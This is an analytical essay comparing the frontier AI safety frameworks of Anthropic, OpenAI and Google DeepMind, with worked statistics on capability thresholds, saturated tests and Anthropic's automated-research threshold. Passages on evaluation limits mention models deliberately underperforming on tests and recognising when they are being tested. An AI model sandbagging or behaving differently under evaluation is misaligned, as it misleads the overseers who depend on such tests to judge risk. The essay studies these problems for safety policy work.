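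The companies build similar models, so these differences mostly reflect judgements about what to list. Anthropic says its policy covers only the catastrophic risks it prioritises most and that it handles other concerns elsewhere. OpenAI explains in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it deals with persuasion outside the framework, for example by restricting the use of its tools in political campaigns.

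According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible. Requiring a danger to be measurable is understandable, since nobody can enforce a threshold without a way to tell when a model has crossed it. But it means that a serious danger can go untracked because nobody has worked out how to test for it. OpenAI partly makes up for this with a second list of dangers it is still studying, which includes models that deliberately underperform on tests.

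### How the ladders come back

Anthropic started with a single scale. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of the policy, from 2023, paired levels of capability with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels. Anthropic committed to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

Anthropic moved away from a single ladder of levels over the next three years. In October 2024 it stopped applying the levels to whole models and used them only for safeguards, so that a model could need stronger protection against one danger than another. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level one step ahead, because capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". The current version of the policy has no fixed list of controls for future thresholds, and instead expects developers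 to make a strong argument that the danger is under control.

This is more flexible but harder to check, because two companies can disagree about what counts as a strong argument. Anthropic acknowledges the problem and thinks third parties should ultimately judge such arguments. It also says it can't commit to following its industry-wide recommendations if competitors don't. It promises to delay development only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, so crossing a threshold doesn't automatically stop development.

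OpenAI still uses a short scale in each domain. In 2025 it dropped the "low" and "medium" levels, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), leaving High and Critical. A model at High needs safeguards before release, and a model at Critical also needs them during development. But the same level leads to different safeguards in different domains. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the update, notes that only the cyber category triggers safeguards against the model's own misalignment. A High rating in biology therefore doesn't mean the same thing as a High rating in hacking, and the number of High ratings a model has would be a poor measure of its danger.

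Google DeepMind calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In April 2026 it added lower Tracked Capability Levels in certain domains. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these trigger assessment and proportionate safeguards when a risk is significant but not yet critical. A lower threshold gives a company more time to prepare, which matters a lot when a single new model can jump several points above the previous trend.

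Developers have also used general capability to decide when to run their domain tests. The 2024 version of Anthropic's policy required a comprehensive assessment after each fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines computing power with better algorithms, or after six months of improvements made following pretraining. A company that schedules tests this way could be late to notice that a model has improved sharply in one domain and hardly at all in others.

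### Predicting hacking ability from a general score

Suppose a developer sets a threshold of 70 on a hacking test. A general index predicts that a new model will score 60, and the residuals have a standard deviation of 8. The threshold is then 10/8 = 1.25 standard deviations above the prediction. If the residuals follow a bell curve, the model has about an 11% chance of exceeding the threshold.

That risk might be acceptable for one model, but with ten such models and independent residuals, there is a 67% chance that at least one passes. To keep each model's risk at 1%, a developer could skip the hacking test only for models predicted to score about 51 or lower.

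Specialised training makes predictions from the index much less reliable. If training on security work adds 6 points to a model's hacking score without changing its index, the chance that the score passes 70 rises from 11% to 31%. The developer knows about this training and can allow for it, but outsiders who see only the index can't.

Running the test is far more informative. If the model scores 60, and the test's error has a standard deviation of 3, there is less than a 0.1% chance that its true level is above 70. The general index can identify models that clearly don't need the expensive test, but it can't replace the test for models near the threshold.

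Cyber ECI is a cybersecurity version of Epoch AI's capability index. Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry of Epoch AI used it to compare closed and open-weight models. The October 2026 issue of *The Epoch Brief* gives the main scores.

| Model | Cyber ECI |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 157 |
| GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model | 160 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 162 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 165 |
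| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | 171 |

The best open-weight model performed about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. This delay limits how much a threshold can achieve, because a company can block dangerous requests to its own model, but people who download an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. If the gap stays the same, defenders have roughly half a year after the first closed model reaches a given hacking ability to fix weaknesses before a downloadable model reaches it too. Some of the scores come from only a few tests, so the length of the delay is uncertain.

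Opus 5.5 and Astra also tied for first on the general ECI that month, with 169 each, so someone who had looked only at that index would have picked the right two models to worry about. The cyber index adds more information when a model is specialised, or when someone needs to know whether a model has reached a particular level of hacking ability rather than just which model is ahead.

Anthropic has no cyber threshold in its scaling policy, even though one of its models tied for first on this index. The company may still have good safeguards against hacking, but the policy doesn't commit it to strengthening them at a specific capability level.

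### Tests that are too easy to rule anything out

A model that fails an easy test almost certainly lacks the dangerous capability, but one that passes may or may not have it, because the real task is usually harder than the test. As models improve and pass more of the existing tests, developers lose their evidence that the models are safe.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, which was then still in development. This is weaker than finding that Astra had the capability. Treating the two alike is cautious and avoids rewarding a company for poor tests.

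Time horizon estimates had the same problem. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, but the 95% interval went up to 60 hours because the model could already do nearly all of the tasks. Harder tasks take a lot of work to make. Having two skilled people complete each of fifty 32-hour tasks would alone take 3,200 hours.

Even a test that a model always fails gives limited reassurance. If the model fails 20 tasks out of 20, its true success rate could still be as high as 14% (the upper end of a 95% interval). After 100 failures out of 100, it could still be as high as 3%. An attacker who made 50 independent attempts at that rate would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. Where attackers can easily make many attempts, a developer therefore needs either a very large number of tests or tests that the model fails even though they are easier than the real task.

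A model may also fail a test it could have passed, because it refused to answer or deliberately underperformed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

Developers have turned to other evidence, including staff surveys. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could fully replace an entry-level colleague, and they said no. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that its staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were not detailed enough, and earlier METR research had found that people's answers to such surveys are poorly calibrated.

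### The threshold for AI research

Anthropic's threshold for automated research currently focuses on AI research. A company crosses it if either its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress speeds up dramatically, probably because of automation.

The second condition is met if Anthropic observes or expects "aggregate capabilities" to have progressed as much in one year as they would have in two at the earlier pace, and if it judges that automation is plausibly a substantial cause. For instance, if the combined effect of more compute and better algorithms used to grow 9-fold a year, doubling the pace would mean growth of about 81-fold (9 × 9) a year.

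So a policy with separate domains includes a single scale. METR estimated the pace from the AECI, and everything that affects that index, such as the choice of benchmarks and the assumed curve, also affects whether Anthropic appears to have crossed the threshold.

METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews. They estimated that progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, just below the threshold, with an interval extending well above it. Bot Mutiny adds that METR guessed AI caused about 80% of the acceleration but called this substantially uncertain. On that guess, AI would account for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, and progress without it would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

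METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. This suggests that AI had not reached the first condition, full replacement of researchers, even though the second was close to being met. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

The threshold was hard to apply. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Any threshold has to be set somewhere, even though no sensible safety plan would treat 1.97 and 2.03 differently.

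In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Both can be true because an early warning threshold is meant to be reached before the risk becomes high.

On 10 November Anthropic announced in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A document dated the day before said that Claude Mythos 5.2, the company's newest model, had probably not met the threshold. Both can be true because the pace of progress describes a company's research and not any single model, so no profile of Mythos 5.2 alone could have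 shown that Anthropic had met the threshold.

### When a harmful project needs several skills

Suppose a harmful project has three independent steps that must all succeed. The table compares two models that could carry it out.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Average | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 16% |
| Model B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 22% |

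A has the higher average but is less likely to finish the project. The same weakest-link problem affects scores for artificial general intelligence, but here the project itself determines how to combine the abilities, so nobody has to choose weights.

Separate thresholds can get this case wrong too. If the threshold is 0.8 on each step, A exceeds it on two steps and B on none, so B would not trigger extra safeguards even though it is more dangerous. A developer could avoid this by using simulations to test the whole project.

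The result also depends on who uses the model. If a person has a 90% chance of doing the third step, A's chance of finishing rises to 73% and B's only to 32%. A is much more dangerous in this case because the person makes up for its one weakness. If someone has access to both models and uses the better one for each step, the chance of finishing is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 49%, more than twice what either model achieves alone. A framework that assesses one company's models one at a time will not measure the risk from combining them.

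For A, the third step is the bottleneck. Raising its success rate from 0.2 to 0.4 doubles the chance of finishing to 32%, while raising the first step from 0.9 to 1.0 increases it only to 18%. Developers who know the bottleneck can concentrate their tests and safeguards there. If the experts have identified the wrong step, or if the model finds a way to skip it, those tests no longer provide reassurance.

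The steps in a real project are rarely independent. A model that misunderstands the project may fail at every step, and a capable one may notice and repair an earlier mistake. Multiplying the success rates of the separate steps therefore gives only a rough estimate of the chance of completing the project, and it can be too high or too low.

### A surge across many domains

Domain thresholds are easiest to manage when models cross them one at a time. Suppose a company's best model is 4, 8, 12 and 16 points below its thresholds in four domains, and every score rises by 8 points a year. The company will cross a threshold every six months and can prepare for each in turn. If the pace doubles, it will cross one every three months. If a single new model gains 16 points in every domain, it will reach all four at once.

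The chance that a new model crosses several danger thresholds at once depends on how strongly capabilities in the different domains are correlated. Suppose the model has an 11% chance of crossing each of four thresholds. If the domains are independent, it has a 37% chance of crossing at least one, but only about a one in 7,000 chance of crossing all four. If they are perfectly correlated, both chances are 11%. Real domains are somewhere in between, but the strong correlations between AI benchmarks suggest that a model is far more likely to cross several thresholds together than four separate risk assessments would imply.

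Some safeguards work against many dangers at once. Better security makes a model harder to steal, whether the thief wants it for hacking or for biology. But each domain needs its own filters for dangerous requests and its own experts to check them, so a company could easily run short of both.

This is the main reason to keep a general measure alongside the domain thresholds. Anthropic justifies its threshold on AI research similarly, saying that faster progress there could make all the other threats on its list develop very quickly.

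On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the pause was meant to let safety and security measures keep up with development.
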